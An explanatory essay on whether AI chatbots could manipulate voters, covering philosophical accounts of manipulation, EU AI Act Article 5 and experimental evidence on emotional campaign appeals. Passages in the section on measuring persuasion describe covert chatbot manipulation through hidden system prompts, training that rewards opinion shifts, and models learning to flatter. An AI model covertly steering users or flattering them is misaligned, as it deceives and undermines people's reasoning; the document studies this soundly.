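# Persuasive and manipulative AI, and how far voters can resist emotional appeals

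## What separates persuasion, manipulation and emotional appeals

Political campaigns and sellers have always used emotion as well as argument to change what people believe and do. They might show a frightening film about crime, play a hopeful song at a rally, or put a photograph of a child beside a request for money. They can now also use language models, which are computer programs that have learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A chatbot built on one can argue with a voter for as long as the voter keeps replying, while having the same conversation with many others. Researchers, regulators and some of the companies that build the models now ask whether such systems could sway an election without voters noticing or resisting.

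The worry is an argument with several steps, and it is easier to judge with the steps written out.

1. Emotional cues, such as music, images or loaded words, change what people choose.
2. Language models can persuade people in conversation.
3. They do so by getting round people's reasoning.
4. People do not notice.
5. People who do know about it are moved all the same.
6. Enough voters meet this kind of persuasion for it to change a result.

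If all six premises hold, anyone with a capable model and a way of reaching voters could shift an election, and voters would have little defence. Only the second and sixth bear on whether an election's outcome could change, since a model that persuaded a million people with honest arguments might still change a government. The third makes the complaint one about manipulation, and the first makes that complaint somewhat more plausible, because it would mean that choices can shift without any new information. The last three concern resistance, meaning whatever keeps a message from changing someone. A person may recognise the message for what it is, discount it, or never encounter it.

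Experiments and surveys can settle most of this, but not premise 3 until someone defines what it means to bypass a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about that definition.

### Six kinds of influence

Many philosophers use "persuasion" only for giving reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses it for any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, including manipulation. The broader meaning is more useful here because an experiment can show that a message influenced people before anyone knows how. Most of the related distinctions come from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019).

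- Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. A volunteer on a doorstep who asks for a vote is persuading, whatever she says next.
- Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. A candidate publishes the costings for a new bus network and invites voters to check them.
- Manipulation gets round a person's reasoning or impairs it. A chatbot that passes for a neutral voting guide keeps coming back to a user's fear of burglary, so as to turn him against one candidate.
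- Deception plants a false belief. A text message tells the other party's supporters that polling day has moved to Thursday.
- Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. A landlord threatens to evict tenants unless they hand over their postal ballots.
- Nudging changes the setting of a choice and leaves the options in place. An election office posts a ballot to every registered voter instead of waiting for requests.

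These categories overlap. Both groups of researchers treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Only some nudges count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but think a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulating customers, since the arrangement influences them without their awareness.

An emotional appeal is a message meant to make its audience feel something. The volunteer, the landlord and the burglary chatbot could all make one, so it does not belong to any one of the six. Still, people are quick to suspect emotional appeals of being manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the philosopher Robert Noggle (2018, revised March 2026), opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation. They include stirring up guilt, heightening a fear and inducing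 a mood that makes a choice look better than it is.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits weak points in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily have become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They reason that someone who argues with us or threatens us does so openly, so we know what we are dealing with, whereas people who find out that they have been manipulated feel played because they did not understand their own motives at the time. The definition has been influential in research on AI. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see.

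The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is the open guilt trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, repeatedly tells her over a weekend that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels dreadful and cancels. Her father hid nothing, yet most people would say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they say, they can take that into account, and the decision is their own again. On this view, a person who often tempts or guilt-trips others openly may deserve to be called "manipulative", but has succeeded in manipulating only those who did not notice.

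That reply depends on the psychological claim that people can adjust for an influence they notice. Klenk gives a counterexample. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her emotionally, yet she comes away from the site angrier at the left every time. If many people are like Marianne, then premise 5 of the argument is true, and the hidden-influence account does not count what happens to them as manipulation. Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. It implies that a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates the buyer only if the buyer doesn't notice, even though the salesman does the same thing either way. A government that accepted this might focus on teaching the public to be watchful instead of acting against such salesmen.

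Noggle's own account concerns the state of mind that the influence produces. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. In the 1996 version of his account, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and baseless jealousy.

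Pressure is the difficulty for this view. Suppose a campaign texts a supporter forty times in a week until she gives ten dollars to make it stop. She believes nothing false, and her irritation is justified. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies by widening the idea of a fault to include choices. He argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is. He calls this the Mistake Account, and he grants in his encyclopedia entry that its central claim about pressure may not convince everyone. A supporter might sensibly decide that stopping the texts is worth ten dollars, in which case she isn't acting against her own judgement.

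Klenk's definition focuses on the manipulator instead. A person manipulates someone if he uses some method to get them to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to them any reasons there may be for doing so. Roughly, he would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons to them. Klenk first called this carelessness, but changed the word to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, when the typical manipulator plans with great care.

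Critics say Klenk's definition is far too broad. Sellers seldom aim to reveal a buyer's reasons, so much ordinary commerce would count as manipulation, as would the way many parents get small children to bed. Klenk accepts this, and holds that manipulation as he defines it is not always wrong, so the ethics of each case must be judged separately. A drawback is that calling something manipulation would no longer imply wrongdoing, as it does when most people use the word.

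Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen thinks that cases of it only resemble one another more or less closely. For practical purposes, Barnhill advises finding the particular feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. This approach suits the argument about elections because premise 3 concerns damaged reasoning and premise 4 concerns concealment, and evidence could support one without the other. For example, a chatbot might openly appeal to people's fears, or it might hide its purpose while offering only sound arguments.

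### When an emotional appeal is manipulative

The three accounts are right not to treat an appeal as manipulative just because it is emotional. Few people think it is manipulative to show a graphic film about texting at the wheel, or to ask a bully how he would like to be on the receiving end, yet both would count if manipulation were any influence other than argument. Some philosophers want to stretch the word "reason" to cover fitting emotions, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, that brings back the original question of which emotional appeals are manipulative.

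Noggle's standard for emotions gives the most usable answer. Fear should be in proportion to the danger, so an appeal helps people respond to the facts if it produces about as much fear as the facts warrant, and hinders them if it produces far more. Claudia Mills, like Noggle in 1996, judges what is warranted by what the influencer believes, while Jason Hanna judges it by what is actually true. A campaign manager who spreads his sincere terror of a nonexistent threat is therefore manipulating people only on Hanna's view. Keith Dowding, a political theorist, proposes that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to emotions they do not share. If a chatbot feels nothing, every emotional appeal it makes would break that condition, unless the feelings that count are those of the people who put it to work.

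Four cases pull the accounts apart.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true warning that frightens | No, if the speaker warns openly | Only if the fear outruns the danger | Only if the speaker would have used it regardless of the danger |
| A false statistic, calmly stated | Yes, if the speaker knows it is false | Yes for a lie; defenders divide over an honest error | Yes for a lie, no for an honest error |
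| Sad music under an accurate claim | Depends on how easily viewers could spot its effect | Only if sadness does not suit the subject | Yes, if the maker wanted the effect alone |
| A chatbot that selects true facts for one side | Yes if it poses as neutral, no if it argues openly | Yes, if the user takes the selection for the whole picture | Depends on whether someone chose the facts to inform or only to move |

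In the case of the warning, a woman on a low-lying street learns that one candidate would stop repairs to the flood wall, and that the last flood left a metre of water in the kitchens there. Her fear is justified, and it is part of understanding the warning. Sending the same message to people on a hill, in the hope that they won't check their own flood risk, would fail on the second account and probably on the third.

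The calmly stated false statistic is the clearest case of manipulation in the table, even though it stirs no emotion. A chatbot can mislead people in a neutral tone, so a study that found little emotional language in its messages would not rule out manipulation.

Whether the sad music is manipulative depends on how it is used. Viewers can hear it, so it isn't hidden in the ordinary sense, but Susser and colleagues also require that viewers can easily work out how it affects their decision. Sadness may be apt in a film about a closed hospital, but sad music under an accurate claim about parking charges makes the claim seem more serious than the facts justify.

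The chatbot with its one-sided facts is the hardest of the four cases, and probably the nearest to what a campaign would want to build. Selecting facts in order to mislead is still a choice, and a defender can't make it equivalent to accidental selection by pointing out that every answer has to select facts and put one of them first. Noggle answers the same defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still may not shove a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Openness can excuse the chatbot, because people know how to listen to an open advocate, such as a barrister or a party spokesman, and they supply the missing half themselves or at least know that there is one. Researchers call persuasion overt when the system openly argues for a position and covert when it hides its aim. Experiments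 with shoppers have tried the covert kind.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and they hold that all manipulation involves it, even when the attempt fails or turns out well. Philosophers call this kind of harm *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts as bad but can be outweighed. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's own interests.

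Manipulation and bad outcomes can occur separately. A chatbot might use an exaggerated story about crime to frighten a voter into supporting the candidate who would serve her best, in which case the only harm is in the process. Her neighbour might read sound arguments, vote accordingly, and get a government that ruins his pension, even though nobody manipulated him.

Philosophers dispute whether manipulation always harms a person's autonomy, their capacity to run their own life. Noggle describes a woman who has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy more than he damaged it, though an honest way of helping would still have been better. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a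 person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology harms people's autonomy has to show it by testing.

Akbulut and colleagues measure the process of manipulation separately from its outcome. For the process, they count how often a model uses manipulative tactics. They measure the outcome only indirectly, because no ethics board would let them do participants real harm. They record whether people changed their beliefs, or what they were willing to do, after talking to the model. They call this result "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative", since some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons. A claim that chatbots manipulate voters therefore needs evidence of both manipulative tactics and their effect on voters, and a change in belief alone does not prove that anyone's reasoning suffered.

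In an election, one misjudged vote does almost no harm to the voter who casts it, and even that harm is hard to define. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to study small effects, which could add up to a large effect across a society.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the law that deals most directly with manipulation by AI, ties its ban to outcomes. Article 5 prohibits certain practices in the EU regardless of safeguards, and the first, in paragraph 1(a), concerns manipulation. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reprints the wording, which sets four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

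1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision comes about in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

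The rule partly reflects the philosophers' accounts. "Subliminal" describes hidden influence in the most literal sense, and an impaired ability to decide is close to Noggle's faulty state. Klenk's concern with the manipulator's attitude is less well represented, since the rule can be met by an effect without an aim. The fourth condition has no counterpart in any of the three accounts, and it means that a system can do harm in the process, in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, any number of times without breaking the rule.

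The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left that ban unchanged. The amending regulation, available on the official law database EUR-Lex, adds two prohibitions to Article 5, one on sexual images of real people made without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). There are now ten prohibitions, and *Chapter II*, an annotated online edition of that part of the Act, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

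The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and each case needs its own assessment. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, one of the Commission's examples of a purposefully manipulative technique is a system that influences what users do by playing background audio or showing images that alter their mood, for instance by making them more anxious. Sad music could therefore meet the first condition even if the claim it accompanies is accurate. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban in some circumstances. A plausible or reasonably likely causal connection between the technique and the decision is enough, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

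The fourth condition, significant harm, is hard to meet in elections. A voter whom a chatbot has moved from one lawful party to another seems to have suffered no significant harm, and neither does anyone else. A regulator could point to the words about harm to a group, and to *Recital 29*, the passage in the Act's preamble that explains this ban and allows for harm that builds up over time. But the recital also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising, provided they comply with the law. *Regulating AI* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes revisions to make Article 5's protection against manipulation more effective. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that EU law on data protection and online platforms already restricts manipulation that relies on personal data or takes place on a platform, so a campaign could avoid violating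 Article 5 and still break the law.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers usually use a randomised experiment to test whether a message causes people to change their minds. They might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to talk to a chatbot and half to a control group that does something else. Random assignment means the two groups start out alike on average in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else. Both groups then rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. If the chatbot group averages 58 and the control group 54, the estimated attitude effect is 4 points. With groups this size and a typical spread of answers, chance could shift that estimate by about 2 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 6 points.

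Effects come in two units. A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages: support that goes from 40% to 44% has risen by 4 percentage points, although it has grown by a tenth. Researchers use "points" in the same way for a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation is for comparing studies that used different scales. It measures how far answers typically lie from their average, and dividing the effect by it gives a number free of the original scale:

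effect in standard deviations = (average with chatbot − average in control group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers in the example have a standard deviation of 25, the effect is 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16. If people had agreed more closely and the standard deviation were 10, the same 4 points would give an effect of 0.4. A large effect in this unit can therefore result from people giving similar answers to begin with, as well as from a powerful message.

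An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved 40 points and the rest stayed put. A 4-point shift on an opinion scale also isn't worth 4% of the vote, because a voter who goes from 20 to 24 still votes the same way. Researchers therefore also try to measure a behavioural effect, which is a change in what people do, such as signing a petition, donating, buying or turning out to vote.

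The choice of control group affects how persuasive a chatbot appears. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the control group read information cards that were also slanted, so the comparison isolates what the conversation added to a one-sided text. The same chatbot might well have looked more persuasive against a group that read nothing. In nearly all such experiments, participants are also paid to sit through the conversation, whereas premise 6 is about voters at home, who can close the window.

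One of the two main ways to get a language model to persuade people is through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message, which the user does not normally see. A campaign could use the prompt to tell a chatbot to favour the campaign's candidate, or never to mention that it has a favourite. Writing a system prompt takes minutes and no technical skill, and researchers can compare the same model under different instructions.

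The other is post-training. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue almost any document but isn't especially likely to help or argue. Developers then train it further, typically on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, which shapes how it behaves with everyone. They could base those scores on how far the answers shift people's opinions. Smith and colleagues warn that steering can also arise unplanned, for instance when training rewards answers that please and the model learns to flatter.

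An investigator who obtained a system prompt could read what its writer wanted. Post-training changes the numbers inside the model, and nobody can read an intention directly from those. Klenk's definition still applies to post-training. A developer who rewards a model for every shift in opinion, and does not care how the model causes it, is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if the model turns out to do it by giving people good reasons.

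## How emotional cues change voting, and by how much

Emotional advertising is the norm in American politics. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* (Grüning and Schubert, 2022) cites a count of 1,425 ads from 1999 and 2000 in which 72% relied more on emotion than on logic, and half tried to make viewers angry. Campaigns evidently believe that emotional appeals win votes. But an emotional ad nearly always contains an argument too, and viewers may be responding to that. To test whether an emotional cue affects votes by itself, a researcher has to change the music or pictures, keep the words the same, and see whether people choose differently.

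### The theory of affective intelligence

The best-known account of why emotional cues might influence voters is the theory of affective intelligence, which the political scientists George Marcus, W. Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen published in 2000. Brader (2005) explains the theory in *Striking a Responsive Chord* and bases his experiments on it.

According to the theory, people learn from experience to associate things with good or bad outcomes. Someone who lost a house in a recession, for example, associates a foreclosure sign with danger. The brain quickly compares each new sight or sound with these stored associations, mostly outside awareness, and the comparison produces a feeling. As a result, people often realize that something is wrong because they notice they are already afraid.

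Two systems, which Marcus and his co-authors call the disposition system and the surveillance system, then govern what a person does. The disposition system manages habits. If things are going well, it produces enthusiasm, and the person carries on as before with more energy. The surveillance system monitors for threats. If it detects one, it produces anxiety, and the person breaks off the routine, looks for information about the threat and considers doing something else. If neither system responds, the person stays calm and acts out of habit.

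A rally with flags and music should make a woman who has voted for the same party for twenty years keener to vote and surer of that party. A grim film about burglaries in her town should make her pay attention to crime, put her party loyalty aside for a while and ask which candidate would deal with it better. She may well still choose her usual party, but while she is reconsidering, another party could win her vote.

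The theory predicts that an enthusiastic ad for a candidate will harden that candidate's opponents, because it strengthens whatever preference each viewer already has. It also implies that a campaign that wants to convert people should run ads that frighten them. Most campaign professionals assume instead that cheerful ads make viewers like the sponsor and nasty ones make them dislike the opponent.

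The word "intelligence" is meant literally, because thinking hard about every choice would be exhausting, and it makes sense to rely on habit when all is well and save the effort for when something looks wrong. If this is right, the first premise of the argument about AI and elections could be true even if the third, that persuasion bypasses people's reasoning, was false, because the frightening film would have made the woman reason more. Frightening her could still harm her, since the surveillance system responds to signs of threat, and a film-maker can supply those signs when there is no threat. A voter who thinks carefully about an invented crime wave is working on the wrong problem, and on Noggle's account of manipulation her fear is faulty however well she reasons afterwards.

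Marcus and his co-authors drew their evidence mainly from the National Election Studies, long-running surveys of American voters. Anxious voters in those surveys paid more attention and relied less on party. Critics replied that a survey can't show whether anxiety caused these differences. Unhappiness with the economy might make a voter both desert the president's party and feel anxious about the president, or she might feel anxious because she has just deserted her party. A survey also can't show that a campaign caused the anxiety.

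Later research on the effects of fear is mixed. In their review *The Use and Consequences of Emotions in Politics*, Searles and Ridout (2017) report that several studies have found that anxious people seek out more political information, but others have found that anxiety interferes with remembering it. Anxious people also tend to put more trust in political leaders, which is not clearly a sign of independent thinking. The effect of a fear appeal also seems to depend on who makes it. Voters generally regard Republicans as stronger on national security, for instance, so an ad that raises anxiety about that subject should help a Republican more than a Democrat.

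### Brader's experiments in Massachusetts

In the summer of 1998, Scott Harshbarger, the Massachusetts attorney general, was running against Patricia McGovern, a former state senator, for the Democratic nomination for governor. Over the ten weeks before the vote, Brader recruited 286 adults from 11 communities through flyers, radio announcements and newspaper ads, and told them he was studying what people learn from television news. They answered 65 questions, only four of them about the elections. Then they watched the first half of a recorded local news programme, with one campaign ad in the commercial break, and answered more questions, with no mention of the ad until the end.

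Brader had made the ads himself, with professional narration. Every script discussed education, crime and drugs, then compared the two candidates. Each had a version for Harshbarger and an otherwise identical one for McGovern. In the plain ads, the narrator spoke over unremarkable pictures of towns and government buildings, without music. The emotional ads combined the same words with more stirring pictures and music.

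Brader needed two experiments because no single script would have suited both moods. The enthusiasm experiment used a positive script, in which things were good and getting better, and the emotional version added uplifting music and warm, colourful pictures of children. The fear experiment used a negative script, in which things were bad and getting worse, and the emotional version added tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. In the enthusiasm experiment, 52 people saw the plain ad and 64 saw the emotional one. In the fear experiment, 55 saw the plain ad and 63 the emotional one. When Brader asked people afterwards how the ad had made them feel, those who had seen the emotional versions reported more hope and excitement in the first experiment and more anxiety in the second.

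The table shows the difference the music and pictures made, in percentage points. The change in campaign interest is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks differences that Brader reports as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

| What Brader measured | Enthusiasm cues | Fear cues |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign | +10* | −2 |
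| Would "definitely" vote | +29* | +8 |
| Remembered the ad and its sponsor | +6 | −6 |
| Remembered a news story related to the ad | −13 | +21* |
| Remembered unrelated news stories | +15* | −4 |
| Wanted to hear more about the ad's issues | +8 | +16 |
| Preferred the same candidate before and after | +16* | −8 |
| Came over to the ad's sponsor | −10 | +26* |

Most of these results fit the theory. Enthusiasm made people more eager to vote and more likely to stay with the candidate they already preferred. Fear had little effect on turnout, but it won people over to the ad's sponsor, including some who had leaned towards the opponent. A rival explanation is that music and pictures simply make an ad more interesting. If so, the enthusiasm and fear cues should have had similar effects, and people should have remembered the emotional ads better, but neither happened.

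Brader also estimated how much each group's final choices depended on the preferences people arrived with and how much on their ratings of the candidates' positions and qualities. Among those who saw the plain negative ad, earlier preferences accounted for 21% of the total influence he measured, and views on the issues for 16%. Among those who saw the fear version, earlier preferences accounted for 2% and issues for 35%. Enthusiasm had the opposite effect, raising the share for earlier preferences from 14% to 37% and lowering the share for issues from 37% to 24%.

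According to the theory, anxiety stops the voter from relying on her standing decision out of habit, so she judges again using what she thinks of the candidates on crime and schools. A less flattering possibility is that the ad changed those opinions as well as her choice. People almost certainly rated the candidates after seeing the ad, since the first questionnaire had so little on the election. An ad that frightened a viewer into preferring Harshbarger could therefore also have led her to say that he was better on crime, and her views on the issues would then match her choice without having produced it. Brader's figures can't show which explanation is right.

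The size of the effects is more doubtful than their direction because each group had so few people. The 29-point rise in intention to vote could plausibly have been anything from about 1 point to 57, and the 26-point gain in persuasion anything from about 10 to 42. In a group of 63, 26 points is roughly sixteen people. A persuasion effect of less than about 16 points would not have been statistically significant in an experiment this small. Because small studies can detect only large effects, those that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

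The table also contains sixteen comparisons, so one or two could easily appear statistically significant by chance. If we demand stronger evidence to allow for this, only the effect of fear on persuasion remains significant. The result on sticking with the same candidate is right at the usual threshold. Brader also reports that, despite random assignment, the groups differed in political motivation before they saw anything, and he had to adjust for it.

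Participants reported what they intended to do minutes after seeing an ad, and nobody checked whether they voted. The race was also unusually open. Both candidates were Democrats, so party loyalty couldn't guide participants' choice, and only 30% could name a preferred candidate beforehand. Brader says experiments like his are good at showing that one thing causes another but poor at showing how large the effect is in the real world. He expected bursts of motivation to fade and rival ads to counter ads like his.

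### Anger and the gloating villain

Anger fits the two-system theory badly because it is unpleasant, like fear, but doesn't seem to make people reconsider. Searles and Ridout describe research in which angry citizens defended their existing views and looked for news that supported those views. These citizens also participated more in campaigns, and Searles and Ridout conclude that anger probably works best for getting loyal supporters to vote.

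Emotional advertising also seems to work best on people who already support the party. Grüning and Schubert showed eight real ads to 146 Americans in the week before the 2018 midterm elections. Viewers felt angrier after an angry ad, and more moved after a touching one, if it came from their own party. Those who felt more said they were more willing to help the candidate, though this is again only an intention. The researchers had also picked ads they thought would stir people.

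The political scientists Gregory Huber, Alan Gerber, Albert Fang and John Cho tested outside the laboratory whether anger could raise turnout, in work summarised in PoliSciData's *Gloating Villains Can Raise Turnout by Triggering Voter Anger*. Anger fades in minutes or hours and an election may be days away, so they looked for a message that would make people expect to be angry later if they didn't vote. On the outside of a folded sheet of paper, the researchers asked readers to think of a person in politics today whom they truly couldn't stand before unfolding it. Inside, they asked readers to imagine how happy that person would be if people like them didn't vote.

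A civic group in Mississippi mailed this "gloating villain" message to 5,000 registered voters five days before the November 2014 election. Three other groups of 5,000 received variants, and 210,940 people received nothing. The researchers then checked the official records, which show whether someone voted but not for whom.

| Message | The reader imagines | Change in turnout, in percentage points |
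|---|---|---|
| Gloating villain | a hated politician, happy that they stayed at home | +1.7 |
| Happy hero | a respected politician, happy that they voted | +1.0 |
| Foiled villain | a hated politician, disappointed that they voted | +0.7 |
| Disappointed hero | a respected politician, disappointed that they stayed at home | 0.0 |

Turnout was 26.9% among people who received nothing. Only the gloating villain had an effect clearly larger than chance would explain, but the test was too small to show whether it worked better than the happy hero or the foiled villain.

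A second trial covered 100,000 people in June 2019, when two Florida House districts held special elections. About 40,000 of them received the gloating villain mailer, eight times as many as in Mississippi. Turnout was 12.6% among people who received no mail and 1.3 points higher among those who received the gloating villain. It was also 1.3 points higher in a third group, who received a "report card" comparing their own voting record with the average voter's.

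This is much better evidence than Brader's that an emotional message can change behaviour, because it comes from official records and the researchers found the effect twice. But the effect is far smaller than Brader's 29 points. For every thousand people sent the Florida mailing, about thirteen voted who otherwise would not have.

It is less clear that anger caused the effect on turnout. When the researchers showed the message to people in an online survey, it raised their anger by 0.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with a message about feeding birds, and it raised smugness by rather more. Emotions this weak seem unlikely to get people to vote. The message also contains something like an argument, that your opponents gain when you stay at home, which a reader could accept without getting angry.

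### Policy and happy memories in the Philippines

While the mailings were about whether people vote, Cruz, Labonne and Trebbi (2026), in *Campaigning to a Polarised Electorate*, tested whether emotion changes whom they vote for during a real campaign. They worked with the Liberal Party of the Philippines, which led the opposition to President Rodrigo Duterte in the May 2019 Senate election. Filipino voters may choose up to twelve senators, and the opposition ran eight candidates under the name Otso Diretso.

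The researchers sorted 195 villages into 65 matched groups of three and assigned one village in each group to each condition. In the first set of villages, party volunteers went door to door, introduced the candidates and their policies, and left a calendar with the same information. In the second set, they did the same but began with an exercise meant to make people feel good. They gave people heart-shaped stickers and asked them to mark birthdays, reunions and other days they looked forward to. Then they asked them to put a heart on election day and to choose candidates who would bring their families more happy moments. Volunteers did not visit the third set. The visits took place one to two weeks before the vote, and volunteers spoke to 14,483 people.

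After the election, interviewers returned to people they had surveyed before the campaign and asked them to mark a copy of the ballot and seal it in an envelope. The copies show only how people said they voted, but they matched the official results fairly well across villages.

The visits won the candidates more votes. In villages without visits, 65% of people had voted for at least one of the eight candidates, compared with 72% in villages with visits. The average number of opposition candidates each person chose rose from 1.30 to 1.56. People in the visited villages also knew more about the candidates and thought better of them.

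The stickers seemed to help at first. At the end of a visit, people who had done the exercise planned to vote for 0.12 more opposition candidates than people who had heard only about policy, and they were slightly more willing to give the volunteer a phone number. But in the election, they voted for 0.22 fewer opposition candidates than the policy-only group, which averaged 1.68. Both groups had learned equally much about the candidates, so the stickers had not distracted people from the policies.

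The early advantage calls for caution because some of it may have been politeness. It rests on what people told a party volunteer on their doorstep who had just helped them mark their family's birthdays, whereas the later figure comes from a sealed envelope. If Cruz and colleagues had measured only the immediate response, as most experiments on persuasion do, they would have reported that emotion helped.

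The results also fit poorly with affective intelligence theory, which holds that good feelings strengthen existing loyalties. It predicts that the exercise would have the largest effect on voters who already disliked Duterte's side. Those voters chose 0.69 more opposition candidates after the plain visit but hardly responded to the visit with stickers. Voters who knew little about the candidates responded equally to both. The theory is about enthusiasm for a cause, and happiness about a birthday may not have the same effect. Cruz and colleagues tested only one fairly gentle technique. They kept to positive emotions for ethical reasons, and note that fear or anger might have worked differently.

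### The small average effects of campaigning

These experiments look different beside the research on campaigning in general, most of which has found that it changes very few votes.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones, in which canvassers talked to voters at the door. Its best estimate of the average effect of letters, phone calls and visits on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. It gives the same estimate for television and online ads, but with less evidence.

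Their explanation is that campaigns have little to add in a general election. Most voters already get what they want to know from the party label, and by the autumn anyone who follows the news has heard the main arguments from both sides. Contact many months before the vote appears to persuade people if researchers measure the effect straight away, but it has gone by election day. Campaigns do better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

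Brader's experiment was such a case, since it concerned a primary between two little-known candidates and he measured the effect within the hour. The Philippine election was also more open than an American one. The average voter used only eight of the twelve votes available, so a volunteer could win support for a candidate without talking anyone out of supporting another. Neither result is a good guide to what an emotional ad would do in a contest between a Republican and a Democrat in late October.

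An average effect of zero still allows exceptions. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could win votes when an opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would care. The organisation behind their nine experiments ran trials early in the campaign to find persuadable voters, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in a briefing on the research that, in one state, this brought in 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a study published in January 2026, raises a similar objection to research on social media, where an average effect close to zero can hide real effects on the groups a campaign targets.

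Television campaign ads themselves have a small effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race during the campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed current ads to a new sample of Americans, with a car insurance ad as the control. Across 59 experiments with 34,000 people, an ad moved opinion of the candidate by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

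They then checked whether the effect differed by type of ad or viewer. Ads that attacked a candidate worked about as well as ads that promoted one, and results were also similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for swing states and safe ones. A later *Errata* corrects several errors in the published figures without changing any conclusion. The largest gain from any ad in any week was 0.43 on the five-point scale, and with samples of that size, chance will produce a few such results.

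Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those outliers, the handful of their experiments with significant results, readers would have seen a few large effects in scattered weeks, some of them in the wrong direction, and theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those ads. A literature built from single small studies can show this pattern even when there is no real effect. The same caution applies to research on emotion, where Brader's study is one of the better ones but is still a single small study.

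The most direct check on emotion comes from campaigns' own ad tests. A company called Swayable tests ads for American campaigns, mostly Democratic ones, by showing them to random groups of people before they air. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses Swayable's complete archive for 2018 and 2020, so failures could not have been left out. The archive covers 146 experiments on 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races for Congress and state offices, 1.2 points in the same kinds of races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential election. Respondents answered right after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects to be much smaller when the ads air.

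They also had assistants code each ad for its tone, the emotion it aimed at, who spoke in it and whether it gave new facts. These features hardly predicted which ads worked. The researchers found "at best limited evidence" for any of the theories they tested, including those about negative ads and ads that try to stir anger or enthusiasm. Features linked to success in 2018 were no longer linked to it in 2020.

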